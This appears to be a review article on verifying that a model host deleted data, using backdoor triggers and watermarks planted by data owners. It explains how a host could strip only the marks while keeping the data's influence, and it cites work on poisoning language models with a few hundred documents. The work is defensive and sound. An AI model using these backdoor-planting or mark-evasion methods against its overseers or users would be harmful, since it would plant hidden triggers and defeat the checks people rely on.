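# Deletion tests and the untrusted model host: how planted marks can be erased while the data's influence stays, and what defends against it

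## What a deletion test checks, and why the host may not be trusted

A deletion test checks whether a machine-learning model still depends on data that its operator has promised to remove. The operator is usually a company selling predictions from a model trained on data that people upload, such as labeled photographs. Later, one of those people asks the company to delete her data. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, point out that she cannot directly tell whether the company complied, and that earlier research on removing data from models had assumed the company was honest.

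The company that stores, trains and serves the model is the *host*. The *data owner* is the person or body whose data went into training. The *verifier* is whoever tests for deletion, either the owner or a third party such as an auditor. One way to test is to hide a signal in the data before uploading them, then check after the deletion request whether the signal is still in the model. But a host might remove the signal and keep what the model learned from the rest of the data.

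### What the law requires

In Europe, Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. There are exceptions, for instance for freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims. The article does not mention models trained on the data.

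Two neighbouring provisions in the text on EUR-Lex (2016), the EU's legal database, matter for testing. Article 24 requires the party responsible for the processing, here normally the host, to be able to show that it complies. Article 19 requires it to notify everyone it disclosed the data to of the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR, whether a trained model still holds personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that someone may be able to extract the data. Regulators must therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and they cannot simply rely on the host's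 assertion that it is. A regulator that finds unlawful processing can order the host to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

The newest official text is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which is dated 7 July 2026 and was open for comment until 30 October 2026. The Board concedes that at the current state of the art "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It wants better output filters or similar measures at once when a scraper unintentionally collects sensitive data, such as health information, that later appears in a model's output. In the longer term, it suggests considering unlearning, which might become an alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms come to guarantee deletion.

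Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs object in Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) that a filter leaves the data in the model's weights and only keeps it from showing. They add that a search engine can verifiably drop a result for one person on request, while a trained model offers nothing comparable. The objection also applies to testing, because someone who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether the host is withholding information or the model never had it.

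### Unlearning, membership inference and marks

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that specified training data no longer influence it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, gives the standard definition. A training procedure A produces a model from the full training data D. The part of D to be deleted is the *forget set*, D_f, and the rest is the *retained set*. Unlearning is *exact* if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a model that A produces from the retained set alone. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two honest retrainings can produce different models, so a verifier cannot conclude that the host cheated just because its model differs from a reference copy.

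The simplest way to achieve exact unlearning is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set, but this takes a lot of compute. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing the compute by splitting the data into separate shards, training a sub-model on each and combining their outputs. A deletion then requires retraining only the sub-model that was trained on the deleted data. This works only if the host built the model that way from the beginning.

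*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing model until its parameters, or only its behaviour on inputs related to the forget set, are close to those of a retrained model. This takes far less computation than retraining, but people can disagree about how close the match must be. Xue and colleagues cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model met one criterion for successful unlearning and failed another.

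The same comparison with what would have come out without the person's data also appears in the law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft of July 2026, discuss how to tell whether an inference about a person depends on that person's records. One method is to process the dataset with and without the records and see whether the inference works only when they are included. If it works equally well both times, it comes from general knowledge about the population. A model that still recognises dogs after a dog owner's photos have been removed is therefore no evidence against the host, because the test concerns only the difference those photos made.

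*Membership inference* is an attempt to detect that difference from the outside by examining a model's behaviour on a record to infer whether the record was in the training data. The EDPB illustrates the privacy risk with a supposedly anonymous dataset about the members of a rowing club. If some of its attributes reveal that Alex was in the original data, they also reveal that Alex belongs to the club.

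After a deletion request, an owner could try the same technique on her own photos, but Sommer and colleagues considered it poorly suited to this. Its accuracy is low because nobody has altered the photos to make them stand out. Some variants require detailed knowledge of the model's architecture, and the approach can also require extra data and computing power comparable to the host's. Another problem arises even when the host is honest. Some approximate unlearning methods adjust the model until membership inference fails on the forget set, and Xue and colleagues warn that the result then depends heavily on the strength of the attack the host used.

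The alternative is to make the data stand out on purpose. A *backdoor* makes a model give a chosen label whenever a secret pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the input, but behave normally otherwise. Security researchers first studied backdoors as an attack, in which someone slips altered examples into another party's training data. Sommer and colleagues instead had data owners plant private backdoors in their own data, as a statistical test of whether it was deleted.

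A backdoor is one kind of *mark*, meaning any signal planted in data or weights so that its later absence can serve as evidence of deletion. Another is Lu and colleagues' WaterDrum, a text watermark that shows up in the output of a language model trained on that text and that the owner detects with a private key. Marks in data have to be planted before training. Most people whose pictures a scraper collected years ago will have planted nothing, and these are the people the EDPB's draft on scraping is concerned with.

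### An owner with 100 photos

Suppose an owner uploads 100 photos to a service that names the subject of a picture. On 50 of them, she puts a small yellow square in one corner and changes the label to "teapot". The other 50 are ordinary pictures of her family and her dog, with correct labels. After the host trains on the photos, the service labels almost any picture with the square "teapot". She then asks the host to delete all 100 photos, and later submits new pictures with the square. The host may have done one of three things.

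| What the host did | Usual label for new pictures with the square | Influence of the 50 ordinary photos | Request honoured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted all 100 photos | the true subject | gone | yes |
| Deleted nothing | "teapot" | still there | no |
| Mark-only deletion | the true subject | still there | no |

In *mark-only deletion*, the mark disappears from the model but the influence of the owner's other data stays. The owner sees only the labels, which are the same whether the host has deleted everything or only the mark. Her test can still distinguish full deletion from no deletion, which is the comparison it was built for.

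Full deletion removes the mark, so a mark that remains is strong evidence against the host, apart from the element of chance in any such test. A missing mark shows that the data are gone only if the verifier assumes that the mark and the rest of the data leave the model together. That is a fair assumption about a host that either complies or ignores the request, but a bad one about a host that deals with the mark separately. This gap is logical, so asking more questions with the yellow square will not close it. Sommer and colleagues compare two hypotheses, that the server deleted the user's data and that it did not. Mark-only deletion belongs under the second by definition, but it produces the answers expected under the first.

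Marking all 100 photos would not be enough either. A photo with a yellow square in the corner still shows the dog, so the model may lose the link between the square and the word "teapot" but keep other things it learned from the photo.

### The host's motives and powers

The most obvious motive for faking deletion is computing cost. Retraining is expensive and must be repeated for every new request or batch of requests. Ignoring the requests would save that money, but a planted mark could reveal that the data was never deleted. If removing the mark is cheaper than retraining, the host can remove only the mark, keeping most of the savings and avoiding that risk.

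The host may also avoid deleting data to protect its model's accuracy. It collected the data to improve the model's predictions, so honest deletion can make the product worse. Losing 100 photos hardly matters to a service with millions of pictures, but it would matter if a hospital withdrew its whole archive of scans or a large share of users left at once.

A host also benefits from passing the test. It must be able to demonstrate compliance, and in a bad case it faces an order to erase the model. Evidence that a mark has vanished is convenient to show a regulator.

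A host can also carry out mark-only deletion without intending to deceive anyone. Backdoors are normally a security flaw, so a careful company has good reason to look for them and remove them. Wang and colleagues developed Neural Cleanse, the defence that Sommer and colleagues gave to their hostile server, to detect and mitigate backdoor attacks. A company that routinely runs such a defence and then forgets a deletion request could erase the mark while keeping the data's influence. The owner's test would give the same result as it would for fraud, which is a reason to be careful about inferring intent from any of these results.

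Whatever the motive, nearly all the evidence that reaches a verifier comes through the host:

- **The weights.** The host can change them at any time, including after a test. It also has the uploaded data and can search them for anything odd.
- **The training records.** A log of a retraining run is a statement by the party under suspicion, unless something independent backs it, such as the hardware and cryptographic proofs that researchers have since proposed.
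- **The answers to queries.** Sommer and colleagues need only black-box access, which means that the verifier sends inputs and reads the predictions. But they assume that the host cannot tell which user is asking, and they suggest anonymous communication tools to make that so. A host that recognised the verifier could treat those queries differently from a customer's.

Xue and colleagues add that a provider may choose which verification results to present, and so give a false impression of compliance.

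Testing a model cannot check everything the law requires. Sommer and colleagues limit their test to one specific model that the host makes available, and they expressly exclude the host's other computing and storage. Querying that model won't reveal whether the host still has the original photos on a backup disk, used them to train a second model for internal use, or sent them to a partner company that should have received notice under Article 19.

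A coordinated European enforcement action in 2025 found weak procedures for erasure requests, inconsistent deletion, and difficulties with backups and anonymisation, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026). These findings concern poor practice and do not show that any host has stripped marks from a model. Sommer and colleagues ran the hostile server in their experiments themselves. They name Clearview AI as a real parallel because of reports that it had violated Twitter's privacy policies. The case for taking mark-only deletion seriously thus rests on what a host could do and would gain, not on a reported incident. Such reports would be rare, since an owner whose mark has vanished sees the deletion test pass and has no obvious reason to complain.

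## 2020: a private backdoor used as a statistical test of deletion

A single picture with a yellow square proves little, because the service may call a dog a teapot by mistake, and a model that has learned to link the square to the word will still sometimes give another label. Sommer and colleagues therefore have the owner send many marked pictures and count how often the chosen label comes back. She can estimate the rates of both errors, so she can calculate beforehand how often a verdict based on the count will be wrong.

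### From the planted mark to the verdict

The marks follow BadNets, a backdoor attack by Gu and colleagues. Only owners who want to check on the host have to do anything. Everyone else uploads data as usual, and the host needs no new software. An owner who takes part goes through six steps:

1. She picks a trigger and a target label at random and keeps both secret. In the experiments, the trigger for a small picture was four pixels at a fixed value. For a news article it was four random words in place of four of the last 15.
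2. She puts the trigger on part of her data, changes the labels of those items to the target label, and uploads everything.
3. Once the model is running, she sends it new inputs with her trigger and counts how many get the target label. This gives her an estimate of p, the rate to expect if the host keeps the data.
4. She also needs q, the rate to expect if the host deletes the data. She can measure it by querying the model before she uploads anything. If it is too late for that, she makes up a second trigger that was probably never in the training data and measures how often that one gets its label.
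5. She asks the host to delete her data.
6. She sends n fresh inputs with the original trigger and counts the hits, meaning the answers that match her target label.

Step 3 also checks whether the test can work. If p is close to chance, either the model did not learn the mark or the host never trained on her data, and the rest of the test is pointless.

### Ten hits out of thirty

The last step is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the host deleted the data, and the alternative is that it did not. The owner accuses the host if the number of hits reaches a cut-off, c. The false accusation rate, α, is the probability that she accuses an honest host, and the miss rate, β, is the probability that she clears a dishonest one. For a given number of queries, raising c lowers α and raises β, so she first chooses the largest α she will tolerate, which determines β.

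If every query independently has the same chance of a hit, the number of hits has a binomial distribution. The chance of accusing an honest host is

α = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = c, c + 1, …, n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. She takes the smallest c that keeps this sum within her limit. The chance of clearing a dishonest host is then

β = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c − 1.

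Suppose the photo service knows ten kinds of object, and a picture with a yellow square comes back as "teapot" one time in ten by chance. The owner sends 30 pictures and accepts at most one false accusation in 1,000. An honest host will produce three hits on average. The chance of nine or more is 0.2%, which is above her limit, but the chance of ten or more is only 0.05%, so she accuses at ten. (Read literally, the formula that Sommer and colleagues print would put the cut-off at nine, but the miss rates in their tables fit the rule given here.)

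What happens to a dishonest host depends on how well the trigger still works when she runs the test:

| p at the time of the test | Hits to expect in 30 queries | Chance that the dishonest host passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 28 or 29 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 94% |
| 0.1 (same as q) | 3 | 99.95% |

A host can therefore pass the test without fully erasing the mark. At p = 0.3, the trigger still works three times as often as expected by chance, yet the host passes more often than not. More queries would expose it. With 300 pictures, the cut-off is 48 hits, and even a host at p = 0.2 passes only about 3% of the time. But once p falls to q, the answers look the same under both hypotheses, and extra queries don't help.

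A half-erased mark is easier to hide in a service with few categories. With 1,000 categories, chance hits are so rare that two hits in 30 are enough for an accusation. A host at p = 0.2 would then escape only 1% of the time, compared with 94% when there are ten categories.

Sommer and colleagues use "deletion confidence" for 1 − β, the chance of catching a host that kept the data. The term is easy to misread because the chance that a host has deleted the data, given that it passed the test, also depends on how common dishonest hosts are and on what they do to the marks.

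The owner also never knows p and q exactly. She estimates them from a few dozen queries, and if her estimate of q is too low, she can falsely accuse an honest host. If she thinks q is 0.1 and it is really 0.2, her cut-off of ten produces false accusations 6% of the time, more than a hundred times as often as she expects. The paper recommends using a q that is rather too high and a p that is rather too low, so that the calculated 1 − β is a lower bound. She can also put prior probabilities on the two rates and average over them.

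### Trials on five datasets

Sommer and colleagues tried the scheme on two collections of handwritten digits (EMNIST and FEMNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR10), photographs (ImageNet) and news articles (AG News). Each dataset had between 500 and 3,383 users. In the main trials, 5% of the users marked half their data, and the test used 30 queries and allowed a false accusation rate of at most 0.001.

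Retraining a model once for every departing user would have taken too much computing, so on four of the datasets the researchers kept a fifth of the users out of training and treated them as users whose data an honest host had deleted. On ImageNet they measured q with triggers that had not been in the training data. The last two columns of the table are for a host that ran the backdoor defence Neural Cleanse.

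| Dataset | Labels | q | p, no defence | Miss rate, no defence | p, Neural Cleanse | Miss rate, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 10 | 11.0% | 95.6% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 66.6% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 8.5% | 99.98% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 71.0% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 7.8% | 95.7% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 75.9% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.08% | 93.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 85.2% | 2.4 × 10⁻²³ |
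| AG News | 4 | 26.5% | 95.6% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | not applicable | not applicable |

Without a defence, the marks worked almost every time and lowered the host's accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than a percentage point on every dataset, for instance from 91.0% to 90.5% on CIFAR10. AG News has the highest miss rate because a model with four labels hits the target label about a quarter of the time by chance, which raises the cut-off to 17 hits out of 30.

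The case for altering the data rests on a comparison in the published version of the work, which was retitled *Athena* and includes further experiments (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022). Membership inference on unmarked data, with the same 30 samples and the same limit on false accusations, missed a dishonest host 95% of the time on CIFAR10 and ImageNet and more than 99% of the time on EMNIST.

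### One owner's verdict and three owners' verdict

The miss rate of 10⁻²² should not be taken literally, because it was calculated from the average p and q over all users, while each owner tests with her own values. If the model did not learn her trigger well, most of her 30 queries will fail together. The formula ignores this because it treats the queries as independent draws at the average rate.

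Sommer and colleagues also calculated how often a single owner would wrongly clear a host that had deleted nothing. The rate was 2.1% on EMNIST, 2.5% on FEMNIST, 3.8% on CIFAR10, 0.04% on ImageNet and 8.1% on AG News. These rates still favour the owner, but they are much worse than the figures in the table.

Some of the variation could lead an owner to think her mark had survived and blame a host that had deleted her data as she asked. A few users got high hit rates even though their data had never been in training. According to the paper, the likely reason is that another user had picked a similar trigger and the same target label. On EMNIST, two triggers interfere with each other when they share three of their four pixels. The problem is worse in image models because they learn to treat a shifted or rotated pattern like the original.

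To reduce false accusations, several owners can average their values of p and q and accuse the host only if the two averages are far enough apart that the estimated miss rate is below 0.001. With three owners, the chance of clearing a host that had deleted nothing dropped below 1 in 100,000 on the four image datasets and to 4 in 10,000 on AG News. The paper gives no corresponding figures for false accusations.

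Another suggestion is for each owner to plant several triggers and judge deletion by the lowest hit rate among them. This protects honest hosts, since a collision would have to affect all of an owner's triggers. But it also helps a dishonest host, which passes as soon as one mark is gone.

Owners can also share a single trigger. Sommer and colleagues tested this against differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record by adding noise during training. On EMNIST, ten owners with a common trigger reached a p of 10.8%, no better than chance. With 30 owners p was 51.7%, and with 50 it was 87.7%. Pooling therefore works well against weak or uneven marks, but it doesn't help against mark-only deletion, because if the host has removed every participant's mark, the average is as low as the individual values.

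### A host that looks for backdoors

The rates under Neural Cleanse come from the only hostile host in the 2020 paper. For each label, the defence searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give that label. A suspiciously small change is probably a trigger, so the host trains the model a little further on correctly labelled examples that carry it. The host ran the defence on each user's data in turn. The trial excluded AG News because the search works on continuous values such as pixel brightness, not on words.

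Neural Cleanse weakened the marks, lowering p from 95.6% to 66.6% on EMNIST, from 95.7% to 75.9% on CIFAR10, and from 93.9% to 85.2% on ImageNet. The miss rate still stayed at or below 4.6 in 100,000 because, as in the worked example, the test only starts to fail when p drops below about one half. The defence also became less effective as more users planted marks, and on ImageNet it then reduced the accuracy of the host's model from 76% to 72%.

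This shows that the test can withstand Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence, which left p well above the range where the test becomes unreliable. Sommer and colleagues also tested two newer defences on CIFAR10. Neural Attention Distillation, which corrects the model using a copy trained further on clean data, gave about the same result as Neural Cleanse. SPECTRE, which looks for suspicious training examples and retrains without them, lowered p to 59.4% and raised the miss rate to 2.8 in 10,000.

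SPECTRE usually found between 40% and 60% of the marked examples, so the researchers also simulated what would happen if a host removed more or fewer of them:

| Share of marked examples removed | p | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 30% | 93.0% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 50% | 80.6% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 70% | 25.2% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 10.1% | 0.999 |

The test loses little power until half the marked examples are removed, and then its power falls sharply. With 70% removed, an owner who accepted one false accusation in ten would still catch the host four times out of five, but few regulators would act on evidence like that. The best defence in the trials came close to removing enough marked examples to defeat the test, and a moderately better one would have done so without finding them all.

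### What has to be true for the test to work

Xue and colleagues class tests like this one as behavioural because the tests rely on the model's answers, not its parameters. The host produces those answers, so the test's reliability depends a good deal on what the host knows about the person asking.

Queries have to be anonymous. Otherwise, as Sommer and colleagues point out, the host could keep a separate model for each user with only that user's data left out. Each owner's test would then suggest that the data had been deleted, while everyone else used a model trained on all of it. Anonymous communication tools hide where a query comes from, and owners can submit queries for one another if the service requires a login. Neither measure hides the query's contents. A host that had spotted the yellow square in the uploaded photos could recognise it in a test picture, whoever sent it.

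The owner must also be able to alter her data, including the labels, before the host trains on them. Sommer and colleagues say she needs at least a few tens of examples. On EMNIST, a single owner with 50 marked digits got a p of 48.3% and a miss rate of 3%. With 100 marked digits, p was 77.5% and the miss rate was 4.1 in 100 million.

The requirement looks similar for language models, at least in order of magnitude. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of altered documents. With 250 altered documents, a trigger phrase reliably made every model produce gibberish, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. A newspaper or a busy blogger could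 supply 250 documents, but someone with a dozen forum posts would have to pool them with other people's or go without a mark.

Sommer and colleagues also suggest a way to cover such people. The US Federal Trade Commission could recruit volunteers, give them software to mark their pictures, and have them spread the pictures across several social media accounts from which a company like Clearview AI might collect them. If the company cannot tell the volunteers from anyone else, how it treats their deletion requests is a fair sample of how it treats everyone's. This is probably the most convincing use of the scheme, but the argument fails if the company can pick out the marked pictures and treat them differently.

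Finally, the test requires that no perfect defence against backdoors exist. Sommer and colleagues think that such a defence probably cannot exist, and they cite work by Feldman showing that a model with limited data has to memorise some of its examples to learn well. But a model can memorise many examples and still lose a particular four-pixel pattern. The host also doesn't need a perfect defence, because lowering p to 0.3 is usually enough, as the worked example shows. *TruVRF* (2024), a paper on a rival verification method, takes the view that the mark is likely to disappear if the host uses a defence during training. From 2022 on, other researchers also developed methods to erase hidden signals without first finding them.

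### Would the owner notice?

To address the concern about better defences, Sommer and colleagues have the owner measure p before she asks for deletion. If the host has a defence that wipes out marks, her hit rate will be close to chance and she will know that the test won't work. She can then try a stealthier mark or use membership inference instead.

This reply works well against a host that routinely cleans its model before anyone requests deletion. The owner gets an early warning, so the host cannot make the test meaningless without the owner noticing. The reply does not help if the mark disappears only after the request.

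Suppose the owner of the 100 photos tests her mark on Monday and gets 29 hits out of 30. She asks for deletion on Tuesday, tests again on Friday, and gets 3 hits. She would see the same results whether the host had honestly deleted her data or had removed only the mark and kept everything else. Monday's result shows only that the mark worked then. If anything, it makes the test more misleading, because a strong mark that suddenly vanishes looks like convincing evidence of deletion.

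The owner's calculated miss rate, β, can also be wrong. She estimates p before the request, but the formula for β needs the value for the model that a dishonest host runs afterwards. Her estimate holds if the host ignores the request, because the model is unchanged, but not if the host responds by removing the mark. In that case, with p = 0.95, she calculates a miss rate of practically zero, while the host's real chance of passing is 99.95%.

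The trials included no deletion request, so they don't show how the test performs against a hostile host that has received one. The host in the trials had to defend its model against all the marks at once, without knowing which users would leave. A request removes that difficulty by telling the host whose data to examine. From 2024 on, researchers responded to the objection that the request and the test concern the same samples by testing on samples the host had never been told about.

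### Marks that fade by themselves

A mark can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Companies keep training their models on new data, which can weaken what the models learned earlier. If the mark disappears this way and the host has ignored the deletion request, the data owner will wrongly conclude that the host deleted the data.

How quickly this happens varies a lot. Sommer and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 model further on 3,840 new unmarked pictures, a tenth of the original training set, and p fell only slightly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) also used CIFAR10 pictures, but they taught a model a series of new tasks, using a training method designed to limit forgetting. BadNets marks failed after two or three tasks. The results probably differ because the first model got more of the same material, while the second had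 to learn new categories.

Routine maintenance can damage the test just as much. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and Zhou, 2024) used a different backdoor test from the 2020 one. Removing a random 20% of the parameters in each layer, a crude form of the pruning that makes models smaller, brought the hit rate close to zero. Further training on the original examples without triggers lowered it too. The test also failed when the deleted samples later re-entered the model unmarked, so even a correct result applies only to the model at the time of the test.

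In language models, how much a backdoor fades seems to depend on the stage of training. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor faded only slowly when they continued general training on clean text. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect from fine-tuning for a particular job. Fine-tuning three backdoored models on ordinary software engineering tasks cut the hit rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

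The target here was one specific command, which the models never issued in 100 trials without the trigger. When chance hits are that rare, even a 7% hit rate can be good evidence against a host, provided the owner sends enough queries. In a test with ten labels, hit rates like these would look like deletion.

To deal with innocent fading, Sommer and colleagues recommend that owners measure p shortly before the request and test soon after it, and they suggest uploading fresh marked data if the mark has become weak. Comparing results with owners who have not asked for deletion would also help. If their marks have faded too, the cause is probably ordinary training. If only the marks of people who asked for deletion have gone, the host has evidently acted on the requests, though that could mean full deletion or mark-only deletion.

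An honest attempt at deletion can cause the same confusion. *SMS* (2025), which proposes a different kind of test, describes backdoor tests as suited to hosts that retrain from scratch. With approximate unlearning, they show only whether the marked samples are gone. In *TAPE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) observed this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. As the unlearning proceeded, the hit rate fell to 0% while the model still classified about 80% of the owner's genuine digits correctly. A host that stopped there might sincerely believe it had finished, and the owner's test would also indicate that the data had been deleted.

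The 80% figure does not measure how much influence the owner's digits still had, because the model was also right about 80% of the time on test digits it had never trained on. Measuring that influence would require comparing the model with one retrained without the owner's digits.

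## 2022 to 2025: marks that are harder to find

A host that looks through the uploaded pictures can find the yellow square, and removing it leaves the dog in the picture. From 2022 on, researchers tried to hide marks in a picture, in a model's weights or in the wording of a text. Some tried using the owner's own data as the mark, without adding anything foreign.

### Marking the model on the way out

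Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *VERIFI*, worked on *federated learning*, in which the data never leave the owners' machines. In each round, the participating owners download a shared model, train it further on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server. The server, which is the host here, adds the average change to the shared model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/n) · Σ (wₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − wₜ), summed over the n owners in the round,

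where wₜ stands for the shared model's parameters in round t and wₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ for owner i's retrained copy. The experiments had 100 owners, ten of whom took part in each round.

An owner in such a federation can do more than the owner of the 100 photos. She trains the model herself, so she can write a mark straight into it, and she can read every parameter. She can also wait. Most backdoor tests need the mark before training starts, when, as *EVE* (2026) objects, people can hardly foresee that they will want something deleted. In VeriFi, the owner plants the mark when she leaves:

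1. She tells the server that she is leaving.
2. In the marking step, she chooses some markers, trains her copy until it reacts to them in a recognisable way, and uploads the change.
3. She tells the server that she has finished, and the server applies an unlearning method for one or more rounds.
4. In the checking step, she keeps downloading the shared model and measures how it does on the markers. If the result has changed by at least an agreed threshold, she leaves reassured. Otherwise she leaves with "distrust".

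On CIFAR10, she marked the model in round 110, the server began unlearning in round 120, and she could check until round 200. A long checking period makes the verdict more certain, but it also lets her keep receiving copies of a model she no longer helps to train.

Marking this late has two drawbacks. The mark arrives with the owner's last updates, although her data may have shaped the model since the first round, and the server already knows she is leaving when it receives the mark. Neither matters much in the main experiments, which assume a trusted server. In the one adversarial trial, a malicious participant rather than the server tried to restore what the model had unlearned. The owner could notice this only in some cases, so Gao and colleagues admit that VeriFi detects such deception only "at a certain probability".

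### Seven ways to unlearn and five ways to check

The trials covered seven unlearning methods and seven datasets, including speech commands, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The figures in the table are for CIFAR10.

| Unlearning method | What the server does | Time | Storage | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without the owner | 8,158 s | 44 MB | −4.17 |
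| Retraining from a breakpoint | Starts again from a stored intermediate model | 930 s | 1,760 MB | +0.18 |
| Calibrated subtraction | Subtracts an estimate of the owner's updates, based on other owners' past updates | 1,516 s | 1,936 MB | −0.82 |
| Generated subtraction | Subtracts imitations of her updates that a trained generator produces | 186 s | none | −0.80 |
| Individual subtraction | Subtracts her own updates | 38 s | 176 MB | +0.13 |
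| Noise | Blurs her update, as in differential privacy | 17 s | none | −6.26 |
| Scale-to-unlearn (new in the paper) | Shrinks her update relative to everyone else's | 22 s | 44 MB | +0.05 |

Gao and colleagues tested whether an owner could verify deletion without markers, by checking how well the model handles her own data. They used four measures, including accuracy and loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. The measures gave a fairly clear signal for retraining and noise but could not properly confirm deletion by the other five methods, because other owners' similar examples keep the model good at hers. Membership inference failed for the same reason, even after full retraining.

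Two of the five markers were familiar kinds of foreign material. One was a BadNets trigger like those in the 2020 test. The other was a set of slightly altered examples near the border between two classes, and this set reacted only to retraining and noise.

A third marker is a watermark in the weights. The owner picks a string of 64 bits and a random matrix. Multiplying the weights of one layer by the matrix gives 64 numbers, each of which she reads as a 0 or a 1. While she trains her copy, an extra penalty pushes the weights towards values that produce her string. Later she repeats the multiplication on the shared model and counts the matching bits. An unmarked model should match about 32 by chance. On CIFAR10, 46 bits matched before the server retrained and 31 afterwards. Coin tosses would give 46 or more matches only about three times in 10,000, so the mark was there before retraining.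 The check requires the weights, so a customer who can only send queries cannot run it.

The last two markers come from the owner's own data. For "forgettable memory", she takes the 10% of her examples whose loss has varied most between rounds, which tend to be unusual examples that nobody else has. She trains her copy of the model until their loss is steady. If the loss begins to vary again after the deletion request, the model is probably forgetting them.

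For "erroneous memory", she takes the tenth of the examples with the highest loss and keeps only those in the most common class among them, for instance badly written sevens that the model reads as twos. She relabels them as twos and trains on them, which lowers their loss. Successful unlearning should raise it again.

Gao and colleagues call these two methods non-invasive because the owner adds no outside data. The term understates what erroneous memory does, which is to deliberately teach the shared model that some sevens are twos. Xue and colleagues describe the approach as label flipping. Erroneous memory also reduced the final model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the backdoor.

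Erroneous memory still did best in the trials. The backdoor did not take hold at all on the four datasets with larger pictures, including both medical ones. The gap widened when the server replaced plain averaging with Krum or the median, two merging rules that limit the effect of updates unlike the rest. The table gives each CIFAR10 result before and after retraining:

| Marker | Plain averaging | Krum | Median |
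|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (hit rate) | 84.8% → 0% | 6.2% → 0% | 9.8% → 0% |
| Weight watermark (matching bits out of 64) | 46 → 31 | 25 → 31 | 26 → 31 |
| Erroneous memory (loss) | 12.3 → 28.1 | 14.6 → 25.7 | 12.1 → 27.1 |

Under Krum and the median, the backdoor and the weight watermark were already missing before any deletion. A careful owner would notice this, but she would then have no deletion test.

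The paper recommends erroneous memory together with its own unlearning method, scale-to-unlearn. The argument for the pair is partly circular, because the paper judges markers by whether they rank scale-to-unlearn above the three subtraction methods, then uses the winning marker as evidence that scale-to-unlearn works. A strong reaction also shows only that the model has lost a mark the owner planted shortly before, not that the influence of a hundred earlier rounds is gone.

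### Triggers that nobody can see

When owners upload their actual pictures, the host can inspect them. *Verifying in the Dark* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) marks sensitive data with invisible backdoor triggers, so that the host cannot pick out the marked items and fake a passing result. The test otherwise resembles the 2020 one, including its use of wrong labels.

*Verifying in the Dark* also tries to make honest deletion easier for the host. It combines the triggers with incremental learning, which updates a model in steps, and adds an index structure to speed up retraining after a deletion. If this works well, it reduces the main motive for cheating, which hiding the triggers does not do.

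Invisibility can weaken the test, because the model also has to notice the trigger. *SMS* measured this on a backdoor test by Hu and colleagues, using a small picture of the digit 7 as the trigger. Each marked picture was a blend,

x′ = (1 − v) · x + v · s,

where x is the original picture, s the trigger and v the trigger's strength, between 0 and 1. (The blend applies only to the corner with the digit.) At full strength, the owner's check recognised the mark 100% of the time on CIFAR10. At v = 0.2, when the digit was almost invisible, it still did so 97.7% of the time. The model's accuracy fell slightly, from 89.2% to 88.6%, probably because it now had to learn different labels for nearly identical pictures.

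A faint trigger can work well, at least when one company trains the model on all the data. But in VeriFi's federation, a smaller or more transparent trigger clearly weakened the mark, because the other owners' updates dilute it. *SMS* also excluded the invisible triggers of *Verifying in the Dark* from its comparison, on the grounds that invisibility had "diminished the verification ability" to some extent.

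### A watermark in the wording

A language model produces a lot of text, which can carry a statistical signal, rather than a single label that a trigger could flip. In *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), owners watermark their writing with an existing method, Waterfall, before they release it.

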